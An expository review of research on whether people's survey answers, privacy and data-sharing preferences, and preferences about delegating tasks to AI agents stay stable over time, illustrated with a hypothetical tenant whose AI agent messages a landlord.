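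Better wording may not make people's answers much more stable. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found that an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer when asked the same question twice in a survey. Despite decades of progress in questionnaire design, that is similar to their estimate of between 11% and 33% for a vote-choice question from 1948. They also randomly assigned people to the old or improved wording of four questions from a large American election survey, and none of the improvements made a statistically significant difference to switching. Their explanation is that clearer or less biased wording tends to move both answers in the same direction, which changes the average but not the rate of switching.

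Four rewrites can't rule out Achen's criticism for every question, and Jenke and King found large differences between questions. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation. Part of that gap comes from the environmental question's seven-point scale, which gave people more ways to differ from their first answer.

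Switching also varies between groups, which can make them appear to disagree when they don't. In Jenke and King's data, it fell from roughly 27% among the youngest adults to roughly 16% among the oldest. Suppose that 80% of both groups truly want an agent to show them each message first. With those rates of switching, a survey would report about 70% support among the young and 75% among the old. A developer might then give younger users a looser default even though both groups want the same thing.

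### Whatever comes to mind

In Zaller and Feldman's model (*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, 1992), people hold many considerations about an issue, some for and some against, and answer from the ones that happen to come to mind. Converse and Achen had both assumed that a person with an opinion has one definite position.

A tenant can sincerely give different answers to the landlord question without having changed in between. Suppose the tenant has ten considerations, and seven favour the agent. If the tenant answers from the first one that comes to mind, the answer will be yes 70% of the time, and two answers will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. If three different considerations come to mind and the majority wins, the answer will be yes 82% of the time, and two answers will differ in 30% of cases.

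The model also explains why answers depend on context. After three questions about data leaks, tenants recall their worries about leaks more easily, so more of them say no. A preference truly changes when the mix of considerations behind it changes, for example after an agent has embarrassed the tenant.

Jenke and King's experiments give this account mixed support. When they limited people to two seconds per choice, about half switched, as would be expected if people chose at random. With six seconds, 26% switched. More time lets people think of more considerations, but it also lets them finish reading the question. In a more direct test, they put the same question before both copies of a choice, so that similar thoughts would be fresh each time. This barely changed how often people switched. The result counts against the idea that the preceding question causes most of the instability, but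 not against the whole account, because the same question can prompt different thoughts on two occasions.

Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in how people decide. They told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked for votes in four separate contests. Anyone trying to vote for the better candidate as often as possible should pick A every time, but 45% did not. Across eight versions of the experiment, about half the participants split their choices similarly. If they chose A with 75% probability each time, to match the odds, their answers to a repeated question would differ 37.5% of the time.

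This is less conclusive than it looks, because people may split their votes over four contests to hedge or to give both candidates something, and neither motive would lead them to answer a single repeated question at random. If some of the randomness does come from the person, rewriting the question won't remove it, but averaging repeated answers still helps.

When people are asked also matters. People who said they had been very preoccupied just before the survey, for example with worries about money or a partner, switched 13 percentage points more often than people who had not been preoccupied at all. Apps tend to ask for permissions when a person is trying to do something else, which is probably a bad time to collect a lasting instruction. Jenke and King also generated 1,500 artificial respondents with Claude, Anthropic's language model, but these switched much less than people did, so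 simulated users can't replace distracted human ones.

### Settled views and moving ones

Converse inferred that most people had no opinion from the fact that old answers predicted new ones as well as recent answers did. Sociologists have since drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the same kind of pattern. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of how people's attitudes develop. If people actively update their views, a change should last, and the latest answer should be the best guide to the next one. If people have settled dispositions, formed early in life, their answers should move away from their usual position and then return to it, so an answer from four years ago should predict the next one as well as an answer from two years ago.

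The results for 183 General Social Survey questions about attitudes and behaviour were somewhat closer to what settled dispositions would produce. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) used a different method and more than 500 questions, and found even stronger evidence of settled dispositions.

People can have a settled disposition without having an opinion on the question asked. The tenant with seven considerations for and three against, for example, would also keep returning to the same mix of yes and no answers. Kiley's dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, estimates for 544 questions how common durable opinions are compared with temporary answers that people put together from stored considerations.

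Short panels may also miss slow change. The General Social Survey panels follow people for only four years, whereas *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and cites growing evidence that attitudes change after major events in a person's life. Today's adults can't have formed a disposition towards AI agents in childhood. They may apply settled views about privacy or trusting strangers to agents, but their views about the agents themselves seem more likely to be still changing. That is a guess, because none of these panel studies examined attitudes towards new technologies separately.

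### Preferences built by the question

In the considerations model, a stable stock of reasons lies behind the unstable answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic went further, arguing that people often form a preference while answering instead of recalling one from memory, and that the method of asking helps determine what it will be. A preference formed this way is called a constructed preference.

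Their main evidence is the preference reversal, which they demonstrated in 1971 with pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50.

Two bets, one safe and one a long shot with a larger prize, are each worth about $3.85 on average. A researcher first asks people which bet they would rather play, and many choose the safe one because it almost always wins. Later, the researcher asks for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and many of the same people put a higher price on the long shot.

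Slovic and others explain this by what each question draws attention to. People asked to value a bet in dollars start from the prize, $16 or $4, and then adjust downwards for the chance of losing, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when they choose between bets, and they give more weight to the probability of winning.

Random error would produce reversals in both directions, but in one of the 1971 experiments, 127 of 173 students set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, while the opposite reversal was much rarer. Repeating either question a month later would not have exposed the problem, because people could give the same choices and prices again and contradict themselves both times. A developer could find something similar by asking some tenants to choose between a cautious AI agent and an ambitious one, and asking others what they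 would pay for each. The payment question might favour the ambitious agent, since the time it saves is easy to convert into money.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a related effect called coherent arbitrariness. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. For each of six products, the students said whether they would pay that price, and then the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of the students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $16.

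The students' relative values made sense. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. But the overall level of their offers depended partly on the irrelevant digits.

In another experiment, the researchers paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. People who had first considered an offer of 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Both groups sensibly wanted more money for longer noises. When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated this experiment in 2014, they found a much weaker effect, so the first offer probably matters less in most situations than it did in the original experiment.

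The same thing could happen with permissions. Suppose one tenant sees the question "May the agent send two messages a day without checking with you?" on a settings page, and another sees the same question with twenty messages. Each then sets daily limits for several kinds of recipient. The first tenant allows two messages to the landlord, four to colleagues and eight to friends. The second allows ten, twenty and forty. Both tenants rank the recipients in the same order and set limits in the same ratios, so both would pass any check for consistency within the session, even though the difference between them may come entirely from the opening question.

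A retest may not detect this either. If the second tenant remembers the limit of ten and repeats it next month, the arbitrary number has become a stable stated preference. To find out whether the starting point mattered, the researcher has to vary it at random between people.

### Defending a choice they did not make

Asking people for their reasons is not a reliable way to check that an answer reflects something real. The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of cases, and often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall named this choice blindness. In a later experiment that reversed people's answers about moral attitudes, they noticed between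 a third and a half of the reversals.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the kind of feedback that developers use to train language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of these choices, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They objected in only 9% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person chose an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

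The experiment undermines the use of fluent explanations as proof that people already held a preference, but it doesn't show that 91% of feedback on AI is worthless. Ordinary rating tasks don't swap people's answers, and the original choices may have been good. Participants could not see the two answers side by side when explaining their choice, and Wu counted a swap as detected only if they explicitly said that the text was not the one they had picked. Some may have been confused but too polite, or too keen to finish, to say so. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire afterwards, and some explanations fitted the answer the person had really chosen.

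Accepting a false record can also change what people want later. Wu cites experiments by Johansson, Hall and others in which swapped faces influenced later choices and reversed political answers shifted voting intentions. If an agent wrongly recorded that tenants allow messages to the landlord, then asked them to confirm the setting, some might adopt the mistake as their own view. Studies that show people their old answers carry some of the same risk, although instructions people wrote themselves, as in PRISM-X, should be easier to recognise than a chatbot's text.

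### Does asking change what people do next?

Psychologists call it the question-behaviour effect when a questionnaire influences later behaviour. If questions about trust made people rely on an AI more or less, a survey would change what it was meant to measure. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 149 people who judged patterns of shapes with AI recommendations. Participants filled in a shorter or longer trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of the task.

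The timing and length of the questionnaire had no detectable effect on how often people followed the AI. How much people relied on the AI matched how reliable the researchers had said it was, and correlated only weakly with the trust they reported. With 149 people spread over four groups, the study could have missed a small effect. Also, a trust scale doesn't give people ideas for new uses of an AI, whereas the landlord question may.

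### Telling the explanations apart

A tenant who changes their answer may hold a real but weak view that small things can tip either way, may hold a definite view that the question measured badly, or may have formed a view on the spot. One retest will rarely distinguish these explanations, but changing the conditions of the retest should. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Weakly held | Badly measured | Formed on the spot |
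|---|---|---|---|
| Make the question clearer | Little less switching | Much less switching | Little less switching, though the average may move |
| Vary the order, options or starting number at random | A modest shift, mostly among people near the dividing line | Little shift | A large shift in a predictable direction |
| Compare people who care about the subject with those who don't | Those who care switch less | Both switch about equally | Those who care are harder to shift |
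| Average many related questions | A stable general leaning appears | The answers become more stable | The answers look consistent, but still depend on the starting point |
| Let people try the thing and ask again | Some views grow firmer and some reverse | Little change | Answers become harder to shift |

Answers will often mix all of these. A tenant may lean slightly against the agent, misread the question and be influenced by the example on the page.

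People should be especially likely to form their preferences only when asked if the use of AI is unfamiliar, because most have had no occasion to consider it before. Wu's participants, who judged text they had never seen before, noticed fewer swaps than people who were asked about their moral attitudes. But this compares separate experiments with different materials, and neither Wu nor Schrills and colleagues varied how familiar an AI use was. Researchers could test this directly by giving half of a group of tenants an agent to use for a month, then asking everyone the landlord question with a randomly chosen opening example. If familiarity makes preferences more stable, the example should have less influence on the tenants who used the agent.

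## Does the privacy paradox show that data-sharing preferences are unstable?

Many people say they worry about their privacy but hand over personal data for very little, a mismatch researchers call the privacy paradox. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015), a review of the research, contrasts surveys in which internet users express great concern with a study in which they valued their browsing history at about 7 euros. If such a small sum can outweigh the concerns people state, an AI agent that relied on their answers would seem to learn very little from them.

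However, a gap between what people say and what they do doesn't show that either has changed over time. The tenant who objected to an AI agent writing to the landlord, but let one do so every week, may have kept both the view and the habit for years. Another tenant may change their mind between March and April about what to share, yet act as they say they would in both months. This tenant shows no paradox, but an agent that relied on the March answer would misjudge what they were willing to share in April. A study can find a paradox by comparing one survey with one observation of behaviour, but testing stability requires taking the same measurement twice.

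This evidence is more direct than that from economics or politics, because researchers asked people about their own data and sometimes watched what they did with it. But most of it concerns websites, shops and scientists. Only one of the studies below involves AI agents, and no participant in that study judged the same situation twice.

### Words first, conduct later

In 2007 Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne published one of the first experiments on the paradox. They asked a small group of students what personal information they would be willing to share. About twelve weeks later, a market researcher asked the same students for that information, and they shared considerably more than they had said they would.

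The students may have changed their minds in those twelve weeks. They may also have felt all along that it is harder to refuse a person than a questionnaire. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the students stated their intentions only once. If they had filled in the questionnaire again just before the market researcher arrived, a change of mind would have shown up in their second set of answers.

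Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker ran a much larger experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2014 every undergraduate there could claim $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. The researchers asked the students for friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen group of them a pizza in return. The pizza made students less likely to protect their friends by giving false addresses, whether or not the students had said they cared about privacy.

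The students also had to pick a digital wallet from a list. The wallets differed in how much they revealed to companies, the government and the public, but students' choices depended partly on the order of the list. A reassuring but irrelevant text about encryption made students less likely to take further steps against surveillance. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, a later experiment on selling data, cites the MIT work as a case where people said they were strongly concerned about privacy but their choices showed only a weak preference for it.

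The MIT results are good evidence that data-sharing choices depend on context, since a pizza or the order of a list changed them within minutes. They don't show how any student would have chosen a month later. The email addresses belonged to somebody else, so they are also an odd measure of how much people value their own privacy.

In both experiments, people protected privacy less than their words suggested. When sharing takes effort, people can also share less than they said they would. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) followed members of a Hungarian online panel. In 2022, they had read twelve descriptions of an imaginary study that would collect their social media data, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to take part. Nine months later, the researchers invited them to a real study of this kind. Of the 769 people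 who were still on the panel and had the necessary accounts, 62% consented, but only 21% donated their data.

The correlation between stated willingness and donation was 0.28. About 35% of those who gave the highest rating donated, compared with about 8% of those who answered zero. Random error in the ratings lowers the correlation, but probably not by enough to explain why it is low. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.6, about the same as self-reports of risk taking, the corrected correlation would be 0.28 / √0.6, or 0.36.

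Time doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. Kmetty and Stefkovics cite an earlier study by Florian Keusch and others, who asked people whether they would donate their Facebook data and then requested it at the end of the same survey. About 80% said they were willing, but only about a third managed to complete the donation. So the gap can be wide even when people have had no time to change their minds. Stated willingness and actual donation had more similar predictors in that study than in the Hungarian one, which might mean that the nine-month delay in the Hungarian study had some effect.

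The effort of donating probably explains much of the gap. Donors had to download their archives from Facebook and Google, upload the files to another website and then answer a long questionnaire. The estimated chance of donating was below 10% for the least educated and above 30% for university graduates, although education had no detectable relationship with stated willingness. Kmetty and Stefkovics suspect that education is partly a proxy for technical skill. Skill can't explain the whole gap, because people who began the upload and gave up had stated less willingness beforehand than those who finished (an average of 5.4, against 7.2). But a developer who interpreted missing files as objections to sharing would be wrong about many of the 79% who didn't donate.

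### Worried people and worried moments

A common test of the privacy paradox is whether people who worry more about privacy share less data. This test compares different people, so it can mislead about what happens when one person becomes more worried. Suppose people in public-facing jobs worry more about privacy than others do, but have to keep detailed online profiles for work. More worried people would then share more on average, even if each person shared a little less whenever their own worry grew.

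To separate the two comparisons, Tobias Dienlin, Philipp Masur and Sabine Trepte surveyed the same 1,403 people in Germany three times, at six-month intervals, between May 2014 and May 2015. People rated their concern about online privacy, how often they disclosed ten kinds of information, such as their address or finances, and how sensible they thought it was to disclose each kind. The researchers used a statistical model to split each person's scores into their usual level over the three waves and their departure from it in a particular wave. They then tested whether usual levels were correlated across people, and whether departures were correlated within a person.

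| Correlation | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Concern and sharing | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Favourable attitude and sharing | 0.66 | 0.15 |

People who were more concerned about privacy than others shared slightly less, and people also shared slightly less at times when they were more concerned than usual. A change in either concern or sharing did not predict a change in the other six months later. Dienlin concludes that online behaviour seems to be in line with users' attitudes, according to Palloks's summary of the study for the University of Vienna.

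This is fair for attitudes but overstates the link between concern and sharing. A correlation of −0.09 means that differences in concern account for less than 1% of the variation in sharing, so an agent deciding what to disclose would learn almost nothing from asking how worried someone is in general. The link between attitudes and sharing is much stronger, but this may be partly because the questionnaire listed the same ten kinds of information when asking about each. Sharing was also self-reported, and people may remember their behavior as more consistent with their views than it was.

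The study is more valuable as evidence on stability than on the paradox, its main subject. Lasting differences between people accounted for about 74% of the variance in concern, 64% in sharing and 59% in attitudes. These figures are intraclass correlations, so we would expect roughly the same correlations between any two of the three waves. Average concern moved only from 3.67 to 3.59 on a five-point scale. General views about privacy therefore look about as stable as the other attitudes that survey researchers have retested, at least among people who stayed in the panel. The same people showed a weak link between concern and behavior, and fairly steady levels of each.

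### What two dollars of anonymity are worth

Prices give a less reassuring picture. In an experiment published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein offered shoppers at a mall one of two gift cards. One was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases made with it to the shopper's name. Everybody could end up with either card, and only the starting point differed:

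| Starting point | Share who took the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Holding the anonymous $10 card, with an offer to swap | 52% |
| No card yet, anonymous card listed first | 42% |
| No card yet, identified card listed first | 27% |
| Holding the identified $12 card, with an offer to swap | 10% |

Shoppers in the first row decided whether to accept $2 to give up their anonymity, and shoppers in the last row decided whether to pay $2 to gain it. Economists often find that people demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it, and here the gap was very large. A company that ran only the first version would conclude that half its customers value anonymity at $2 or more, while one that ran only the last would conclude that hardly any do.

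The researchers randomly assigned shoppers to the four versions, so the groups should have started with similar preferences. Random mistakes can't easily explain the gap either, because shoppers in every version would have been about equally likely to make them. The gap also isn't a change over time. If the researchers repeated the experiment a month later and got 52% and 10% again, the results would be stable but still wouldn't show what anonymity is worth to a shopper.

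Defaults have a similar effect. At the end of an online health survey, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people for permission to contact them about further surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be contacted, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to avoid it. Much of the difference must come from people who had no strong view or didn't read the line. So when most users have left a switch alone, its setting reflects the designer's choice at least as much as theirs.

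### Orderly choices, noisy prices

*Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes people's valuations of their privacy as highly uncertain and unstable, and attributes this mostly to poor information about what happens to the data. Another experiment in the same journal, *Management Science*, suggests that people are better at comparing uses of their data than at pricing them. In *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, Lee and Weber (2023) gave participants two personal reports, on their intelligence and body composition, and let them decide how many other people would see each.

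In the first stage, participants solved 20 problems. In 16 of them, fewer viewers for one report meant more for the other. Lee and Weber then checked whether the choices contradicted one another. Suppose someone could have had 8 viewers for the intelligence report and 6 for the body report, but chose 4 and 10. They should not pick 8 and 6 in another problem where they could have had 4 and 10 with viewers to spare. Economists call the general form of this rule the generalised axiom of revealed preference. People can satisfy it whether they want privacy or publicity, as long as their choices are consistent.

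Most participants wanted few viewers for both reports. Of these, 86% made no contradictory choices in the first eight trade-offs and 88% made none in the last eight. In a separate experiment, where people had to divide losses of money between two accounts, 70% and 68% made no contradictory choices. People were therefore no less consistent about privacy than about money, although these percentages are higher than they would be over all sixteen choices, because eight choices leave limited room for contradictions.

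In the second stage, participants put prices on combinations of viewers. Lee and Weber define monetary-value noise as how much people lose through pricing errors, judged by the preferences they revealed in the first stage. For example, someone might prefer to have five strangers see their body report rather than ten, but demand less money for ten than for five. They may then end up with the option they like less and too little money to make up for it. Participants who had contradicted themselves in the first stage also lost more through pricing errors. Dissatisfaction with one's own intelligence or body fat score did not seem to make prices noisier.

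The session lasted at most two hours, so it measures noise and inconsistency, not change over time. But it suggests that the starting point in the gift card experiment may have influenced how people converted privacy into dollars without changing the order of their preferences. That would fit the idea that people construct some of their preferences while answering. An agent is probably safer asking a question such as "Would you rather your landlord or your employer saw this?" than asking for a price.

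The laboratory choices were also somewhat related to everyday behavior, which the strongest version of the paradox would not predict. Participants who wanted many viewers scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher on public sharing in social networks than those who wanted few. The two groups didn't differ reliably in how much data they gave shops and apps in exchange for money or services. Neither result is precise, because only about 20 people were in the group that wanted many viewers.

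### Privacy attitudes from year to year

Average concern about privacy has changed a good deal over the decades. Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles, in *Ctrl-Shift*, cite American surveys in which the share of people concerned about threats to their privacy rose from 64% in 1978 to 84% in 1995. Support for giving up privacy for security rose sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001, then fell towards its earlier level.

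Goetzen and colleagues compared 6,676 responses from 2019, 2020 and 2021. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, Americans became more willing to let medical researchers use data from fitness trackers, and less willing to let the government use personal data to assess terrorist threats. Both shifts were still there a year later. By 2021 Americans had also become less accepting of police use of genetic data to solve crimes, a change the researchers tentatively link to the growth of the Black Lives Matter movement.

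A single score for "concern about privacy" could have missed these shifts, because they ran in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. They look more like true change than random error, since random errors would not move a whole population one way and keep it there for a year. But these group results don't show how many individuals changed their answers.

Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, came closer to retesting individuals. People in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom read short descriptions of how somebody might use data for research or public planning, and rated how appropriate the use was on a seven-point scale. In December 2022 each person rated four descriptions, covering health records, phone location, household energy use and social media respectively. In May 2023, 1,110 of them rated the same four again, in the same order.

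The averages barely changed for any country, type of data or recipient taken separately, but some combinations of these changed more. In the UK, for example, people became less accepting of companies using health data and more accepting of universities using it. Each combination has fewer ratings, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Gerdon reported changes in average ratings, but not how often individuals gave the same rating twice. The averages could therefore hide a lot of switching, as they did for the 100 imaginary tenants. Because these people judged the same data, recipient and purpose on both occasions, a correlation between their December and May ratings would show how stable data-sharing preferences are when the question specifies those details.

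### Who receives what, and on what terms

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in her theory of contextual integrity that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, so privacy does not require secrecy. Five things describe a flow: the type of data, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the conditions under which it travels, such as consent or confidentiality. A patient can consistently tell a doctor about their depression and be outraged if an employer asks about it. Purpose is not one of the five, but the setting and the conditions usually cover it.

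The theory suggests that some apparent instability comes from questions that omit these details, much as Achen argued about vague policy questions. Someone who would always let an app send health data to a doctor, but never to an employer, can give a steady answer only if the question names the recipient.

How comfortable people are with sharing data depends a great deal on who receives it. In *Taste for Privacy*, Lovato, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) asked 782 students at an American university how comfortable they were with sharing identifiable data with 17 kinds of recipient. The students were consistently most comfortable sharing with friends, medical professionals and relatives, and least comfortable sharing with strangers and companies they had no dealings with. Their comfort with sharing data with the police varied widely. Students of colour were less comfortable with this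 than white students, and non-binary students were less comfortable than men and women.

When Lovato and colleagues call the ranking stable, they mean that students broadly agreed with one another. They surveyed the students up to seven times over two years, then averaged each student's answers to reduce noise. They could have used the repeated surveys to measure whether each student's preferences changed over time, but they did not do so in this paper.

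The terms of a transfer affect people's willingness to share data even when the data and the first recipient stay the same. In the experiment on secondary markets, people took a personality test whose results were linked to their identity, then decided whether to sell those results for real money to an anonymous fellow participant. When the experiment highlighted that the recipient could profit by reselling the data, people were less likely to sell, and those who did asked for more. Neither the larger number of people who might see the data nor any difference in risk between recipients explained the effect.

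This counts as true change, rather than context dependence, if the reluctance lasts. People who learned from the experiment that buyers could resell their data should still be reluctant a month later. If they already knew but were not thinking about it, their reluctance may fade once nobody reminds them.

Contextual integrity is probably too strong a claim if we take it to mean that detailed questions always get stable answers. In the political surveys, people repeated their answers to ordinary questions more often than their choices between options that differed in many ways at once, and better wording did little to reduce switching. Specifying the data, recipient, purpose and conditions makes a permission less ambiguous, but it also gives a tired tenant more details to misread.

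### When an agent sends the message

*It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people draw different limits when an AI agent shares information on someone's behalf. Its 169 American participants each judged ten scenarios from a pool of 60, all of which broke ordinary privacy norms. In one, a person tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of a friend who has survived violence from a partner.

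For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification. The least revealing version mentioned only that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing named her, the park where she jogs and the place where she attends meetings. Participants said yes or no to each version.

Guo and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of six conditions. The participant played the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about, and the sender either wrote the message personally or let an AI agent send it automatically. In 20 of the scenarios, senders shared information about themselves, so there were only two roles.

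Use of an agent had no significant effect on acceptance overall. Instead, it made people less tolerant of names and other identifying details, whether the information was about the sender or someone else. It did not significantly change how they reacted to the amount of detail. A follow-up analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, gives an idea of the size of the shifts:

- Recipients' acceptance of messages that fully identified the sender fell by 28 to 30 percentage points when an agent sent them. For messages that identified a third person, it fell by 13 to 15 points.
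- Recipients became 14 to 16 points more accepting of the more detailed messages about a third person, as long as nothing in them identified that person.
- People sending information about themselves became about 24 points less accepting of messages that named them, except for the most detailed ones, where the change was not significant.
- People whose information somebody else was sharing showed no significant shift.

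Even when the data, recipient and purpose are the same, people's answers can depend on whether a person or a program is sending the data. A developer therefore could not safely apply the limits people set for their own emails to an agent that writes for them. But different participants judged the human and AI senders, so the experiment measures a difference between groups. It doesn't show that any one person holds both views, or would still hold them next week.

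When Guo and colleagues compared two different scenarios that the same person had judged, the yes-or-no answers for corresponding messages agreed 64% of the time on average. This is not a retest result, because a person with firm views about each scenario could still answer them differently. Two people who judged the same scenario in the same condition agreed 59% of the time, so a person's answers about one scenario were only a slightly better guide to their answers about another than a different person's answers about that other scenario.

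Random mistakes may explain some of the disagreement within a person. If people applied the same limits in every scenario, they would have to make mistakes about 24% of the time for agreement to fall to 64%. The economists' repeated choices implied an error rate of 15% or 16%, which would give about 75% agreement. So the scenarios probably made a difference too, as we would expect from contextual integrity. To measure how much, researchers would have to show each person some scenarios twice.

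General traits were a poor substitute for specific questions. People with a high need for privacy were not significantly less accepting overall, and neither age nor attitudes to AI predicted acceptance. But need for privacy did matter when messages fully identified someone other than the sender. Estimated acceptance was then 25% among people one standard deviation below the average need for privacy and 15% among those one standard deviation above it. For anonymous messages, it was about 72% in both groups. An agent told only that its user is "a private person" might withhold harmless details and still mishandle names.

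### A myth, or resignation?

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that the paradox does not exist, because people disclose information based on the risk in a particular situation, while their statements about valuing privacy are much broader. Giving a shop an email address for a discount, for example, does not show that someone places little value on privacy. Solove adds that nobody could manage their privacy well across hundreds of companies, even with better information, so the law should regulate how companies use data instead of leaving people to protect themselves.

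The German panel supports the first part of this argument. Sharing was closely related to people's views about sharing particular kinds of information, but almost unrelated to their general concern about privacy. The argument is weaker when what people say and what they do concern the same thing, as with the students who gave a market researcher the information they had meant to withhold. It also doesn't explain the gift card results, because the two cards and the risk were the same in every version.

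Nora Draper and Joseph Turow offer a different explanation, which they call digital resignation. People want control over their data but have concluded that they can't get it, so they go along with whatever companies ask. Draper and Turow also argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with jargon and misleading labels. In a 2015 American survey that Turow led, 58% of respondents wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had accepted that they had little. Resignation would explain why concern can stay high for years without changing what people do.

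Lovato and colleagues interpret their results as support for resignation, because students kept using social media despite their discomfort with sharing data with the platforms. But the students had not simply given up, since each step up the seven-point discomfort scale went with 37% higher odds of a more private account setting. A private profile hides posts from strangers but not from the company, so students may have been using the one control that worked. The survey is a weak test of resignation because it didn't ask students whether they felt powerless.

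Resignation is a poor explanation where people had an easy way to protect themselves. The MIT students could choose a more private wallet from the same list, and they could get the Bitcoin without giving a friend's real email address. Those results, like the ones with the gift cards and the pre-set box, are easier to explain if small features of a situation influence choices that people don't feel strongly about. But that explanation is also incomplete, because it would not predict differences in concern that stay steady over a year or orderly choices about who may see a medical or intelligence report.

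Contextual integrity explains well why people's willingness to share data differs between doctors, employers and strangers, but it explains the effect of defaults less well. Gerdon's respondents rated opt-in and opt-out about equally appropriate overall, although the theory treats them as different conditions of transfer and so might lead us to expect a preference. If most people find either rule acceptable, the doubling of consent in the health survey is probably due more to inertia and inattention than to norms.

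A system that learns from behaviour would have the most difficulty if these explanations were true of different people. Two tenants may both let an app read their messages, one because they don't mind and the other because they have given up looking for the setting that stops it. Their records would be identical and equally stable. An agent that took the second tenant's record as permission to share more would be mistaking resignation for consent, and another year of observing the same behaviour would make it more confident in that mistake.

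## Do people keep the same view of which tasks AI may do for them?

A person may happily let an AI agent book a train but refuse to let it comfort a friend. Surveys provide detailed, direct evidence of how delegation preferences differ between tasks. There is much less evidence on whether people keep the same view over time. Few researchers have asked the same people the same delegation question more than once, and those who have mostly report averages rather than individual changes, so part of this section relies on attitudes to AI in general.

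### Travel, therapy and doctors

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). The survey covered 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person saw one task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

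Travel scored highest, with an average of 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest, at 1.51, with 32% of answers being "none". Opinion was more evenly divided on personal finance, where people gave AI the whole task in 17% of answers and nothing in 19%. In this sample, 62% had a positive attitude to AI, so the general public would probably delegate less.

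Yijia Shao and others studied paid work in 2025. According to Wheeler and colleagues, the study covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations, and workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an AI agent. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries about AI filling four social roles. People were most willing to accept AI as a companion, followed by mental health adviser, teacher and doctor. Women were less willing than men in every role. Willingness varied by nearly 30 percentage points across countries, even after the researchers adjusted for what people thought and felt about AI.

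The two rankings differ on mental health. The Americans wanted more AI involvement in physical health (1.95) than in mental health, but people in the larger study were more willing to accept an AI mental health adviser than an AI doctor. One likely reason is that the Americans rated separate medical tasks, such as suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms, while people in the larger study judged whole roles, and few people would hand over everything a doctor does. The same person could give both rankings without changing their mind, so a developer who had seen only one could easily mistake it for a fixed order of preferences.

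### Nine answers from one sitting

Wheeler and colleagues call their design "repeated measures" because each person answered the same questions about nine tasks, but nobody answered about the same task twice. If a tenant gives travel a 3 and mental health a 1, we know the two answers differ, but not whether they would still differ next month.

We can estimate how much random error might matter. Across all tasks, the answers have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If their reliability is 0.6, as it is for self-reports of risk taking, the error in a single answer has a standard deviation of 1.3 × √0.4, or about 0.8 points. For the difference between two answers, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.8 × √2, or roughly 1.2 points.

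The average gap between travel and mental health is only 0.9 points. With 289 people, that is enough to show that the group prefers delegating travel. But for a tenant whose true gap is 0.9, error alone would reverse the order more than one time in five.

### Writing the email and sending it

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words how an AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. The researchers conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One respondent, for example, wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any.

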